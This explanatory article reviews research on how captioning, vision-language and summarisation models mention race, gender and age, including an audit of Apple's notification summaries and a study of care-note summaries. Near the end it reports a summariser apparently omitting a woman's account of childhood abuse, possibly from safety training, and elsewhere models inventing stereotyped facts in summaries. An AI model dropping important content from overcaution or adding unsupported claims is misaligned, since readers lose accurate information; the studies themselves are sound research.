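AI age estimates are good enough for broad descriptions but poor for exact ones. *VLAgeBench* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was wrong by 4.9 years on average across photographs of people of all ages. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) counted an answer as correct if it was within five years of the recorded age. On one dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right for 88% of people aged 18 to 29, but only 40% of those in their thirties and 50% of those in their forties. On another, three smaller models were right for only 8% to 32% of people aged 70 or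 over, and their wrong guesses were mostly too young.

All of these models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may well be more accurate. But no improvement in image recognition will reveal a person's ancestry or how they describe themselves.

### Guessing from the scene

A model can state the right gender for a bad reason. It may have learned that people on motorcycles are usually men, and write "man" without using any evidence from the rider's body. This was a serious problem in the captioning models of 2018. In the photographs that Burns and colleagues used, men outnumbered women by about three to one, and a standard model gave the wrong gender for 34% of the women but only 4% of the men. The model also exaggerated the patterns in its training data. Of the human captions that mentioned a person with a motorcycle, 40% described the person as a man, compared with 81%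 of the model's captions.

To fix this, they blanked out the people in the training pictures and penalised the model if it still favoured one gender. The penalty was the gap between the probabilities of "man" and "woman". If the model gave "man" 60% and "woman" 20% for a blanked-out figure, the penalty was 0.4. If it gave each 10% and the rest to words such as "person", there was no penalty. A second rule rewarded the model for favouring the right word when the person was visible.

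With both rules, errors about women fell from 34% to 13%, and errors about men stayed below 5%. But the model also left out gender more often. The share of men it correctly called male fell from 75% to 59%, because it used neutral words for many more of them. Burns and colleagues didn't count neutral words as errors. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) doesn't either, but it separately records when a caption doesn't reveal gender. A blind visitor looking for a male colleague would want to know both how often captions get gender wrong and how often they leave it out.

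Newer models rarely make such mistakes when gender is plain, so Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested pictures in which it isn't. They used an image generator to make 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing faceless figures or workers hidden by their equipment. A human checker threw out any picture with a visible sign of gender. Each of the four models then had to guess "male" or "female" in one word. The guesses were heavily male, even from the three models that kept their descriptions neutral:

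| Occupation | Women among US workers | "Male" guesses, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 5% | 100% in all four |
| Pilot | 7% | 58–88% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88–98% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% in all four |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

Makeup artists were the only group that all four models mostly called female. The models weren't just applying statistics about who does which job, or they would have called nearly every cleaner a woman. When one model had to list its evidence before guessing a florist's gender, it wrote that people associate flower shops with women and then answered "male". A smaller test with real photographs of construction workers and nurses gave similar results.

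A guess like this can be less accurate than a coin toss. Suppose a model captions pictures of 100 hairdressers whose gender isn't visible, and 92 of them are women, the same share as among American hairdressers. If the model calls 92% of hairdressers male regardless of their gender, it will be right about 15 times. If it calls them all women, it will be right 92 times, but the other eight captions will call a man a woman because of his job.

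The experiments also show that a small visual cue can change how strongly a model associates a person with a gender. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared what a model had encoded about each part of an image with lists of male and female words. They took the 20 closest words and scored them from −1 (all male) to +1 (all female), so 15 female words and 5 male ones would score +0.5. Giving a construction worker a pink hat roughly halved the male score, and changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female score.

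The forced guess was an artificial test, since writing a caption doesn't normally require one. But a stock-photo catalogue with a compulsory "male" or "female" field would also force the model to guess. Adding a "not visible" option would be an easy improvement.

Models also use the surroundings to judge race. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas cropped their photographs tightly around the face, InternVL2.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 52% on Indian faces and from 42% to 19% on Southeast Asian faces. The wider pictures showed more of the person's hair and clothes as well as the place, so cropping removed some fair evidence. But context can also mislead. Another model, LLaVA, was 80% accurate on white people in the cropped pictures and 62% accurate in the wider ones.

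An AI can also guess from text near an image. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 inferred social media users' gender almost as well from their names and posts alone as it did with their profile pictures added. So the word "woman" in a caption may have come from the name "Alex Maria" beneath the photograph. The name might be good evidence, but a sighted person doesn't see it in the picture.

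### Describing only what is visible

A describer who is unsure of a person's race, gender or age could mention just the skin tone, hair and clothes and leave the rest to the reader. Nearly all the screen-reader users Bennett and colleagues interviewed preferred this when nobody knew how the person identified. An example in Cooper Hewitt's guidelines describes two people of unknown gender, one wearing a halter top and looking over a bare shoulder, and the other laughing and pushing back their long hair.

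This approach has advantages. The people in the photograph keep the right to say what they are, and blind readers can draw their own conclusions, or none, much as sighted people do. Hanley and colleagues add that a reader's conclusion stays private, whereas the person described can find a published label. Someone who discovers that Facebook has labeled them a man may mind that more than a few readers' private assumptions.

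A sighted person judges gender from many small details at once, often without being able to list them. A caption gives only two or three, so readers rely too heavily on those. Hanley and colleagues imagine alt text that includes "person" and "red nail polish". Many readers will conclude that the person is a woman, although a sighted viewer would have seen the nails along with a face, a build and a way of standing. Cues also affect each other, so "long hair" with "guitar" may suggest a different person than "long hair" alone. The describer's choice of details therefore influences the reader's guess about gender, even when the describer declines to guess.

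A further objection is that writers' choice of cues already depends on the categories. Earlobes are as visible as skin, and some are attached while others hang free, but no guideline asks writers to mention them. Writers mention skin tone because societies have sorted people by it. Hanley and colleagues suggest that a very homogeneous society might not even need words for differences in skin tone or eye shape. "Dark-skinned" is more cautious than "Black", but choosing to mention skin tone still reflects racial categories.

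Some categories also have no good substitute. If the young East Asian man in the waiting room has skin as light as the old man's, mentioning skin tone won't convey the difference a sighted visitor notices. Describing the shape of his eyes would, but many readers would find that more offensive than "Asian". So the compromise works tolerably well for the woman at the desk but fails for the young man. A describer who applies it to everyone will convey the race of only some people.

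Appearance terms can also be inaccurate. Elobaid asked four models to place people on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types from lightest to darkest, and counted answers within one step of the recorded type as correct. Even trained dermatologists agree only moderately on these types. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 90% of the time on one image collection and 88% on the other, while the three smaller models scored between 43% and 54%. One of them, Qwen 2.5 Omni, answered "type 3" for almost everyone in the second collection. It still scored 50% there, because type 3 counted as correct for types 2, 3 and 4. In alt text, that model would describe people with the lightest and darkest skin the same way.

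The compromise also doesn't settle whether a trait is relevant enough to mention. A caption about parking doesn't need to mention a person's race or skin color, even if the writer replaces "Black" with the more careful "dark-skinned."

### Putting doubt into words

A describer who needs to mention an attribute but isn't sure of it can say so, though some ways of doing this take more words than others. "A man who appears to be Black" is four words longer than "a Black man", which is a lot in alt text of about fifteen words. Over forty photographs in a social media feed, a listener would hear 160 extra words. Ranges add fewer words. "In his fifties or sixties" is two words longer than "in his fifties", and it shows the reader how wrong the estimate might be.

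Facebook tried stating its uncertainty about each tag separately, but users found this "cumbersome and hard to interpret", as Hanley and colleagues report. It settled on opening every automatic description with "Image may contain". The phrase is short, but it comes before both a car in plain view and a shaky guess about a beard, so readers can't tell which details are doubtful. People who hear it dozens of times a day will probably stop noticing it.

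Hedging the descriptions of some people and not others can mislead readers. They look for a reason behind an unexpected phrase, so "a man and a person who appears to be a woman" suggests that the second person's gender is in doubt, when she may just have been standing further from the camera. If she is a trans woman, the phrase could be hurtful as well as misleading. When gender doesn't matter, a describer can write "two people". When it does, they can hedge both descriptions or look for better evidence. The page where the picture appears may give her name and pronouns, and the describer can write "described in the article as" to show where the information came from.

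The right hedge also depends on the kind of doubt. "Probably in her sixties" makes sense because the woman has an exact age that someone could check. "Probably Hispanic" implies that a sharper photograph would settle the question, which it often wouldn't. "Appears Hispanic" at least makes clear that the writer is reporting an impression. Hedging doesn't justify including an attribute that didn't belong in the description. "A lawyer who appears to be Black parked badly" is more cautious than "a Black lawyer parked badly", but it draws even more attention to the lawyer's race.

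## Equal mention and the unstated default

If the lawyer who parked badly had been white, most writers would have written just "a lawyer". Linguists call this asymmetry markedness. Speakers add something to signal a marked category but not an unmarked one. In English, "lion" can mean any lion or a male one, while "lioness" has an extra ending and means only a female. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) describes how scholars extended the idea from grammar to social groups. People often treat whiteness and masculinity as norms and leave them unnamed, but label other identities.

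The group that descriptions leave unmentioned becomes the assumed default. Someone who reads ten articles about "a lawyer" and one about "a Black lawyer" may conclude that the other ten lawyers were white, and that lawyers are normally white. Telling readers not to assume this may not help much. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites experiments in which masculine words meant to cover everyone made listeners think of men, even after the researchers told them that the words included everyone.

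The default also depends on the role. Men are the default for surgeons but not for nurses, and people mention sex more often when it doesn't fit the traditional idea of a job, as in "female surgeon" and "male nurse". *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) takes both examples from earlier research.

### Three forms of consistency

Equal mention is the norm that if a description states an attribute for one person or group, it should also state it for others in the same position. People who ask for consistency can mean any of three things:

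| Consistency | Consistent example | Inconsistent example |
|---|---|---|
| Among people in one description | "A Black woman and a white man at a desk" | "A Black woman and a man at a desk" |
| Between like cases | Every staff portrait on a website states race | Only the portraits of Asian staff state race |
| Between attributes | A writer leaves out race and gender because neither matters | A writer leaves out race because it doesn't matter, but states gender anyway |

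A writer can check whether a description treats the people in it alike by reading that description alone, but has to compare many descriptions to check whether they treat similar cases alike. If a clinic's website shows one doctor per photograph, no single caption can treat two doctors differently, but the captions together might state race for all four Asian doctors and for none of the 16 white ones.

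A writer can be consistent without mentioning race as often as gender, but there should be a reason for the difference. One explanation for mentioning gender more often is that everyday English nouns and pronouns indicate gender but not race. This doesn't justify the habit, because writers can use "person" and "they" instead.

A better reason is that race is often harder to tell from a picture than gender. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, two people labelled 648 images, and their agreement on race was 0.654, where 1 is complete agreement. The project also compared their gender labels with its model's and found no case where one label was "male" and the other "female", though the labels sometimes differed on whether gender was visible at all. But this reason doesn't apply when the page states the person's race.

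Sometimes the purpose of a text justifies mentioning some attributes and omitting others. In race-blind charging, prosecutors read a case file with race removed before deciding whether to charge a suspect. A sample text in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) masks the suspect's race but keeps "male, mid-30s". The procedure exists to prevent racial bias, so removing only race makes sense. If prosecutors also charged men more readily than women on the same evidence, keeping "male" would need a separate justification.

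### Naming everyone or naming no one

Equal mention rules out describing the people in the clinic's waiting room as "a Black woman and three other adults" and a child. It allows a description that states the race of all four adults, and it also allows "four adults and a child". The choice between naming everyone's race and naming no one's depends only on relevance. Stating everyone's race in the insurance file about the puddle would be useless, while leaving out everyone's race in a summary of a racial discrimination complaint would hide what the complaint is about.

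Judging relevance case by case can still produce unequal mention. Suppose a company has ten teams, each with nine white members and one Black member, and a system has to point out each person in the team photographs. It mentions race only if race alone identifies the person. "The Black colleague" identifies one person, but "the white colleague" could mean any of nine. Across the ten teams, the system states race for all ten Black people and none of the 90 white people, although it applied the same test to everyone.

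Human judgement can widen the gap in whose race gets mentioned. A writer who asks "Does race matter here?" may answer yes more readily for someone outside the default group, because that person's race caught the writer's attention. Each decision can seem reasonable on its own, so nobody notices the pattern. One remedy is to decide for a whole set of pictures at once. On a page about a company's staff, every caption would state race if it matters there, and otherwise none would. To point people out in the team photographs, the system could give each person's position in the picture.

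### When unequal mention is justified

The page about the clinic's first Black director can state Dr Cole's race even if her predecessor's page never stated his, because her appointment ended a run of white directors and his continued it. A writer can test this reason by reversing the groups. The appointment of the first white president of a historically Black college also ends a run, so a writer who mentioned Dr Cole's race but not the president's would be marking a group instead of an event. The reason covers an article about Dr Cole's appointment, but not a notice about opening hours that she signs five years later.

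Mentioning race or skin color for only some people can look justified when it isn't, because the reason for mentioning it may apply to the others too. If alt text for the photograph from Little Rock describes Elizabeth Eckford as "a Black student" and the people behind her as "a crowd", it leaves out that the crowd was white, which is as much a part of the event as her being Black. A medical website has good reason to state whether a patient with eczema has dark or light skin, because the rash looks different on each. If the site labels only the dark-skinned patients, it treats light skin as the default, and a blind reader has to guess which pictures show it.

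A writer's surprise is a poor reason to mention an attribute, but it's hard to prove from one caption that surprise was the reason. Van Miltenburg compares two descriptions. "A little boy is eating pie without utensils" reveals that the writer expects people to eat pie with utensils. "A girls basketball game" may reveal that the writer thinks of basketball as a boys' sport, or the writer may just be giving helpful detail. To tell which, someone would have to check how often the same writers mention boys when boys are playing.

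### What people write in captions

The basketball example comes from Flickr30K, a collection of more than 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions by paid online workers. Van Miltenburg noticed that these workers seemed to mention a baby's race only if the baby was Black or Asian. A search for phrases such as "Asian baby" and "white baby" found 14 pictures, two of which were about white strollers. Van Miltenburg then sorted by hand all 697 pictures whose descriptions contained the word "baby". Dividing one count by the other gives the share of babies whose race at least one worker mentioned:

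| Baby | Pictures | Pictures with a racial term | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 | 1% |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 5% |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 11% |

When a white baby got a racial term, only one of the five workers had used it. For Black babies the average was two of the five, and for Asian babies it was three, including workers who labelled the mother instead.

The gap is large but is based on 12 pictures, and the search would have missed phrases such as "Chinese baby". Even for Black and Asian babies, the search usually found no racial term, so descriptions can mention race rarely but still very unequally.

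The workers also often guessed people's race. They called many dark-skinned people "African-American" whether or not the photograph came from the United States, and called people who looked Asian "Chinese" or "Japanese". Groups that get more labels are likely to get more wrong ones. Julia Hockenmaier, the lead researcher behind Flickr30K, told Motherboard that she "would not be surprised" if some captions conveyed stereotypes, though this wasn't the intention.

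In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017) checked whether the pattern was specific to English by comparing English, German and Dutch descriptions of the same 1,014 pictures, with 5,070 descriptions in each language. German and Dutch workers mentioned that someone was white only to contrast them with a person of another ethnicity in the same picture, and English workers did the same with five exceptions. Workers were therefore fairly consistent about the people within one description, but inconsistent across similar cases. They could also suggest indirectly that someone was white, with words such as "blonde".

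The study proposes three reasons why workers mention race or ethnicity:

- Some people in the pictures wear traditional dress, such as kilts, which is meant to show that they belong to a group.
- White people are the largest group in all three countries, so workers treat white as the default and mention it only to match another label in the same sentence.
- Workers have to write something even about a dull picture, and they may fear that the people paying them will reject a description that is too general.

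The study didn't test these reasons against each other. Traditional dress can't explain most of the baby pictures, and pressure to write something explains why workers add a detail but not why they mention race more often for some groups. The default explains the gap best, and descriptions by workers in Asia support it. English speakers called a woman taking a photograph "Asian", while Chinese workers called her "middle-aged". Japanese workers describing pictures from COCO, most of which come from Europe and the United States, used "foreign" and "overseas" so often that the researchers changed the instructions to forbid those words. These are anecdotes rather than measured rates, but they suggest that the default depends on who is writing.

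English captions for COCO follow the same pattern as those for Flickr30K. Zhao and colleagues found that the captions mention race eighteen times as often for Black people as for white people. Of the captions that did use a racial term for a white person, 27% also mentioned someone of another race. COCO shows 7.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned ones. At these mention rates, captions for 7,500 white people and 1,000 Black people would contain about two racial terms for the white people and five for the Black people. Most of the examples of racial terms that a model gets from such captions therefore describe the smaller group.

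Van Miltenburg doesn't recommend removing these habits from the training data, because the captions would then be less representative of how people describe pictures. A system that has to interpret what people write also works better if it has learned that someone who writes "baseball player" probably means a man. This is a good argument for letting a model learn the unstated default, but not for letting it follow that default in the descriptions it writes.

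### What models write

Older captioning models rarely mentioned race. Zhao and colleagues trained six models on COCO and examined their captions for 10,969 pictures, and five of the six never used a racial term. The rarity of such terms in the training captions doesn't fully explain this. "Japanese" occurs 69 times in those captions and "soaked" only 61, yet one model wrote "soaked" six times and never wrote "Japanese". The sixth model used racial or cultural terms for 14 pictures, including ten for which no human writer had used any. It described one of those ten, a crowded farmers' market, as a street scene with a Mexican restaurant.

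*How do image description systems describe people?* (Van Miltenburg, 2020) analysed the output of nine models from 2016 and 2017. All nine used gendered nouns and words for age, but only two ever mentioned skin colour, and only one mentioned ethnicity, always for Asian people. The models came close to equal mention of race because they mentioned almost no one's. Those that mentioned hair colour did so only for women.

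Models that learn from text on the web can also acquire the default. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. CLIP scored "a photo of a person" higher than "a photo of a white person" for 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces in three collections. For Black and Asian faces, it tended to give the higher score to the text that named their race. White was therefore only a partial default, and in one collection the racial label scored higher for most white faces too.

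Models that write longer descriptions state race more often, and unequally. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) used sets of pictures that varied the person's race and gender but kept the scene nearly the same. Across ten scenes, the models often used "Black" and "African-American" for Black people, but didn't use "white" or "Caucasian" for white people. They also used "urban", "ethnic" and "diverse" more for Black people. These words can be euphemisms for "Black", and a simple count of racial labels would miss them.

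Some newer models may mention race less. Huang and colleagues listed the words that most distinguished each model's descriptions of a group. The lists for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro included "asian", "africanamerican" and "hispanic", while GPT-4o's lists for the same three groups contained no racial label. GPT-4o may still have stated race, because a word can occur without being among the most distinctive. The lists don't show how often either model mentioned race, and both models date from 2024.

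Marin-Llobet and colleagues give rates for gender, using pictures of workers whose gender wasn't visible. LLaVA, the only one of their four models that often stated gender, did so for 80% of delivery drivers, 57% of cleaners, 45% of florists, 37% of babysitters, 7% of construction workers and no chefs. It nearly always described these workers as male. The main exception was hairdressers, 27% of whom it described as female and 8% as male. Gender was equally hidden in all the pictures, so LLaVA treated like cases inconsistently.

 

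Counting labels becomes less informative as models switch to appearance terms. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, asked 304 Americans how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had a given physical attribute. Of 316 attributes, such as "a defined jawline", 53% were significantly more strongly associated with one gender than with the others. A caption can therefore suggest one person's gender and not another's without using a gendered word for either. However, participants rated each phrase in isolation, and a full description might strengthen or cancel the association.

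### A study that counts every mention as bias

If any mention of race, gender or age is a fault, the simplest remedy is to make models mention them less. *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time* (Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this for race, gender, age and body type by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing.

Their main method has three steps:

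1. Run the model on 256 pictures with a question about the attribute, such as the person's race, and on 256 ordinary requests.
2. Subtract the average activations for the ordinary requests from those for the questions. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction, *a*, that represents mentioning the attribute.
3. While the model writes, remove the part of each activation *h* that lies along this direction, so that *h* becomes *h* − (*a*·*h*)*a*.

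An activation of (3, 4) and a direction of (1, 0) would give (0, 4). Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

GPT-4o then counted mentions in the models' output. These are the results per 1,000 outputs for FACET, a collection of real photographs:

| Attribute | LLaVA-1.5 before | LLaVA-1.5 after | Llama 3.2 before | Llama 3.2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 21 | 1 | 136 | 24 |
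| Age | 242 | 102 | 246 | 125 |
| Gender | 1,095 | 949 | 2,169 | 2,800 |

The counts are per 1,000 outputs and can exceed 1,000 because one output can contain several mentions. Before steering, LLaVA mentioned gender 52 times as often as race, and Llama 16 times as often. Steering reduced mentions of race and age but made Llama mention gender more. The exact numbers are uncertain, because GPT-4o found 21 mentions of race per 1,000 LLaVA outputs, while a second method based on counting word pairs found 635.

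Ratzlaff and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning these attributes is "often benign and even useful", and say they aim to reduce unnecessary mentions. But their measure counts every mention. They instruct GPT-4o to annotate descriptions "for bias" by counting mentions, and give "A black woman and a white man" as an example with a count of two. By the same method, "a Black woman and a man" would count as one, so the unequal description would get the better score.

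The measure also doesn't account for what the user asked for. One of the five test prompts asks for five keywords that describe the person's characteristics, and another asks the model to pretend to be the person and describe itself. An answer to either could reasonably include the person's age or gender.

The study reports mentions for all racial groups together, so it can't show whether steering made the rates more equal across groups. Suppose a model mentions race in 100 of 500 descriptions of Black people and 20 of 500 descriptions of white people. If steering cuts these to 50 and zero, total mentions fall by more than half, but all the remaining ones are in descriptions of Black people.

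Harmful omissions don't count against a steered model either. GPT-4o checked whether LLaVA's descriptions matched the pictures, and steering hardly changed the result. But a description can match a picture and still leave out something important. On one set of AI-generated pictures, steering LLaVA away from race also made it correctly mention people's occupations 30% less often. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) counts both imposing an identity on people and failing to recognise a group as harms. A measure that just counts mentions can detect only the first.

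Removing one attribute can also bring in another. In one sample output, LLaVA described "a young man with blond hair", but when steered away from gender, it described "a tan-skinned person". In another, steering away from age removed "elderly" but added the claim that the woman was "a native of India".

Other studies define the fault more narrowly. Panda and colleagues looked for unsupported inferences, stereotypes and pity in descriptions of disabled people, instead of counting mentions of disability. *BioPro* (2025) measures the share of captions with gendered words, separately for pictures where gender is unclear and pictures where it is visible. It combines these into one score, where lower is better: √(*u*² + (*v* − *v*₀)²). Here *u* is the share when gender is unclear, *v* is the share when it is visible, and *v*₀ is the original model's share when it is visible.

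Suppose the original model used gendered words in 90% of captions where gender was visible. A new model that never used them would score 0.9, although it would be perfect by a plain count of mentions. A model that used them in 10% of unclear cases and 80% of visible ones would score 0.14. But the formula counts any departure from the original model's 90% as an error. If readers needed to know the person's gender in only half of the captions that mentioned it, a model that left it out of the other half would score 0.45, worse than if it had kept every needless mention.

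## Summaries that keep or drop what the source says

When a source states a person's race, gender or age, a summariser can keep the attribute or drop it. It can also add one that the source doesn't state.

### Keeping, dropping and adding

Suppose a housing association's files contain this note: "A 68-year-old Hispanic man reported the broken lift on Tuesday. He says the caretaker told him that people from his country are used to stairs." The repair team and the complaints officer each want a summary.

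| Act | Summary | Reader | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | A Hispanic man reported a broken lift | Repair team | Needless mention |
| Drop | A man complained about a remark by the caretaker | Complaints officer | Harmful omission |
| Add | A Mexican man reported a broken lift | Either | Unsupported claim |

A summary is usually called faithful if its source supports everything it states. Only the third summary fails that test. A developer who checks only for unsupported claims would approve the second one, even though it leaves out an allegation of discrimination.

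Whoever wrote the source presumably had a reason to state an attribute, which is an argument for keeping it, but they may have had a different reader in mind or filled in a form that asks for everyone's ethnicity. Shortening a text also makes each remaining word more prominent. "Hispanic" is one of 25 words in the note and one of seven in the repair team's summary, so the summary's readers are more likely to wonder why it's there. Germany's press council holds editors responsible for mentioning a suspect's origin when they copy it from a police release, and the same reasoning applies to a company whose software does the copying.

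### Apple's notification summaries

Apple Intelligence, the AI built into Apple's devices, summarises notifications, messages and emails without being asked. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the non-profit AI Forensics, reports an audit of the model behind it, which has about three billion parameters and runs on the device. The auditors wrote 200 fictitious news stories that stated the main character's ethnicity, with four versions of each. They had the model summarise each version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*.

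| Ethnicity stated in the story | Summaries that kept it |
|---|---|
| White | 53% |
| Black | 64% |
| Hispanic | 86% |
| Asian | 89% |

The model dropped "white" most often, as it would if white were the unstated default. But the gap between Black and Asian people is 25 percentage points, more than twice the gap between white and Black people, so a division between white people and everyone else doesn't explain the results. The figures also don't establish AppleInsider's interpretation that the model assumes most people are white, because each story stated the person's ethnicity, and only someone who read the summary alone would have to assume it.

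A summariser like this can widen a gap that already exists in its sources. Suppose newspapers state ethnicity for 20 of every 1,000 white people they write about and 100 of every 1,000 Asian people. At the rates in the table, summaries would state it for about 11 white people and 89 Asian people. Asian people would be five times as likely as white people to have their ethnicity stated in the newspapers, and more than eight times as likely in the summaries.

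The auditors also had the model summarise 200 real BBC headlines. It kept women's first names in 80% of summaries and men's in 69%, and it more often referred to men by surname alone. The Decoder notes that research links the use of surnames alone to higher perceived status. First names usually reveal gender, so the summaries also revealed gender more often for women. This result is harder to interpret than the one on ethnicity, because the men and women in real headlines are different people. If more of the men were politicians widely known by surname, the difference could partly reflect fame.

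Another test measured what the model added to the source. The auditors built more than 70,000 scenarios with two people in different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either, as in "The surgeon phoned the nurse because she was running late." A faithful summary would leave open who was late. The model tied the pronoun to one profession in 77% of summaries, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, so about 52% of all summaries made a stereotyped choice.

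All 77 of those choices were unsupported, including the 25 that went against the stereotype. If a developer removed the stereotyping by making the model choose at random, the model would still invent facts about people. The Decoder reports that the model's choices closely matched the actual share of women in each American profession, but nobody can tell from that share which of two people was running late.

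In 900 further scenarios, the auditors covered eight other characteristics, such as age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. One source text mentioned two clients and said that one had tested positive, but not which. The summary attributed the positive result to the gay client. Apple's model invented a link like this 15% of the time, and 72% of those links followed stereotypes. Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third of the size, did so 6% of the time, and 59% of those links followed stereotypes. That makes about 11 invented, stereotyped links per 100 summaries for Apple's model and between three and four for Google's, so a small model doesn't have to make these errors as often as Apple's does. These figures don't measure how often each model keeps a racial label.

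Neither The Decoder nor AppleInsider reports a reply from Apple. Apple did respond to an earlier complaint from the BBC about false summaries of BBC news. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025) quotes Apple's promise of an update to "further clarify" when a notification is a summary. Apple then switched off summaries for news apps, but not for messages and email. A clearer label may lead readers to check a surprising claim, but they won't learn from it that a summary has left out someone's ethnicity.

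### What invented stories leave open

Invented stories are good evidence of cause because two versions of a story can differ only in the word "white" or "Asian". If the model keeps one word more often across many stories, the word must be responsible. Real news stories about white and Asian people differ in too many other ways to show this.

The auditors' scenarios are poor evidence of how often the problem affects users. AppleInsider quotes the auditors' description of them as "synthetic constructions designed to probe specific bias dimensions", and considers the deliberately ambiguous pronouns the biggest weakness. Most messages about a surgeon and a nurse probably make clear who was late. The 77% is therefore a rate for ambiguous sentences, and estimating a rate for notifications would require knowing how common such sentences are.

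The invented stories may also understate the harm of dropping "white", because real writers seldom call someone white without a reason, such as a contrast with another person in the story. If a report describes a white officer stopping a Black driver, a summary that mentions only the driver's race omits that contrast. In an invented story where the label has no purpose, dropping it does no harm, so keeping it in 53% of such stories may already be too often. The audit shows that the model was inconsistent, but it doesn't establish which rate would have been right.

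The auditors reached the model through Apple's framework for app developers, which Apple (2025) says gives "direct access" to the model at the core of Apple Intelligence. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* reports that Apple also trained small add-ons that adapt this model to particular tasks, including summarising, so Apple's own notification summaries may differ somewhat from the audited ones. MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Apple announced a new generation of its models in June 2026, so the audit's figures describe an earlier one.

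### Care notes with the gender changed

Summaries can mention two people's gender equally often and still treat them unequally in what else they say. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, a London School of Economics study, tested for this using notes that social workers in a London borough had written about older people. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to make a second version of each note with only the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four models then summarised both versions in each of the 617 pairs at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

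Rickman distinguishes inclusion bias, where summaries of men and women contain different information, from linguistic bias, where they give the same information in different words. Inclusion bias is a kind of unequal mention, although the facts are about health and behaviour rather than gender.

The two older models, both from 2019, mostly showed unequal mention. For one pair of notes, the summary from Facebook's BART described Mr Smith as "very vocal" and said that he considered himself capable of managing alone. The summary for Ms Smith included the same details but added that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". The added detail may be accurate, since the note could support it for both people. A reader who checked each summary against its note might therefore find no error, and would notice the problem only by comparing the two summaries.

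Google's Gemma, from 2024, showed more unequal wording. The journal version of the study, also called *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, gives these counts:

| Word | In summaries about men | In summaries about women |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 18 | 1 |
| Unable | 373 | 276 |
| Complex | 167 | 105 |
| Despite | 478 | 753 |
| Text | 2,726 | 5,042 |

"Text" is on the list because Gemma often began a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", but began a man's with "Mr Smith has care needs". It described one man as "a disabled individual" and his female counterpart as "a wheelchair user". In another pair, it described the man as "unable to access the community" and the woman as able to manage her daily activities "despite her mobility issues".

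Gemma also used about 5% more words for physical health and 8% more for mental health in summaries about men than in summaries about women. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any of these measures, so a summariser doesn't have to treat men and women differently.

The wording matters because councils allocate care by need. A manager who reads that a woman copes despite her problems may give her fewer hours than a man described as "unable" to cope. The study didn't follow any decisions, so it can't show whether this happens. Google responded that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*.

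Rickman left out notes in which changing the gender would have changed the situation, such as those about domestic violence or a mastectomy. This makes the comparison fair but removes the cases where gender matters most, so the study can't show whether any of the models drops gender when the reader needs it.

Measuring tone was also difficult. One popular program for scoring whether a text is positive or negative gave different scores to the original notes and their gender-changed copies, before any summarising, so Rickman stopped using it. Scores from the two remaining programs were barely correlated (0.09), although both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive.

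### Life stories told to psychologists

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used interviews in which 154 Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. These texts are much longer and more personal than an older person's care note, which describes needs in a few hundred words. Three small open models summarised each interview and listed the person's core values, then did both tasks again with one extra sentence that gave the person's race and gender.

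The second test isolates the effect of the label because the interview stays the same. With the label, all three models were less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among Black men's values. One model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women, and another listed perseverance less often for Black women. The label changed which parts of the story the models selected, and it could affect a summary in this way even if the summary never mentions race.

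Comparing summaries across groups gives weaker evidence, because the people had lived different lives. Subbiah and colleagues tried to allow for this by measuring how far each summary departed from the interview it was based on. They found, for example, that summaries made white men's stories more positive in tone. Many of the differences were statistically significant but small.

Three psychology students also read eight interviews in full and judged the summaries. They found racial stereotypes in up to 21% of one model's summaries of Black people and in none of the summaries of white people. Eight interviews are too few to give reliable rates, but the students could recognise errors that word counts miss. One Black interviewee had described growing up with little positive contact with white people, which one summary called a "hatred for white people". Another summary left out a woman's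 long account of being molested as a child, which may have been the most important event in her story. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught the model to avoid the subject.

### Race in a patient's opening line

One of Rickman's sample notes begins, "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman with reduced mobility." Doctors often introduce patients similarly, with a line such as "a 54-year-old Black man with chest pain". Few object to including age and sex, because both affect which illnesses are likely and which drugs are safe, but people disagree about whether to include race.

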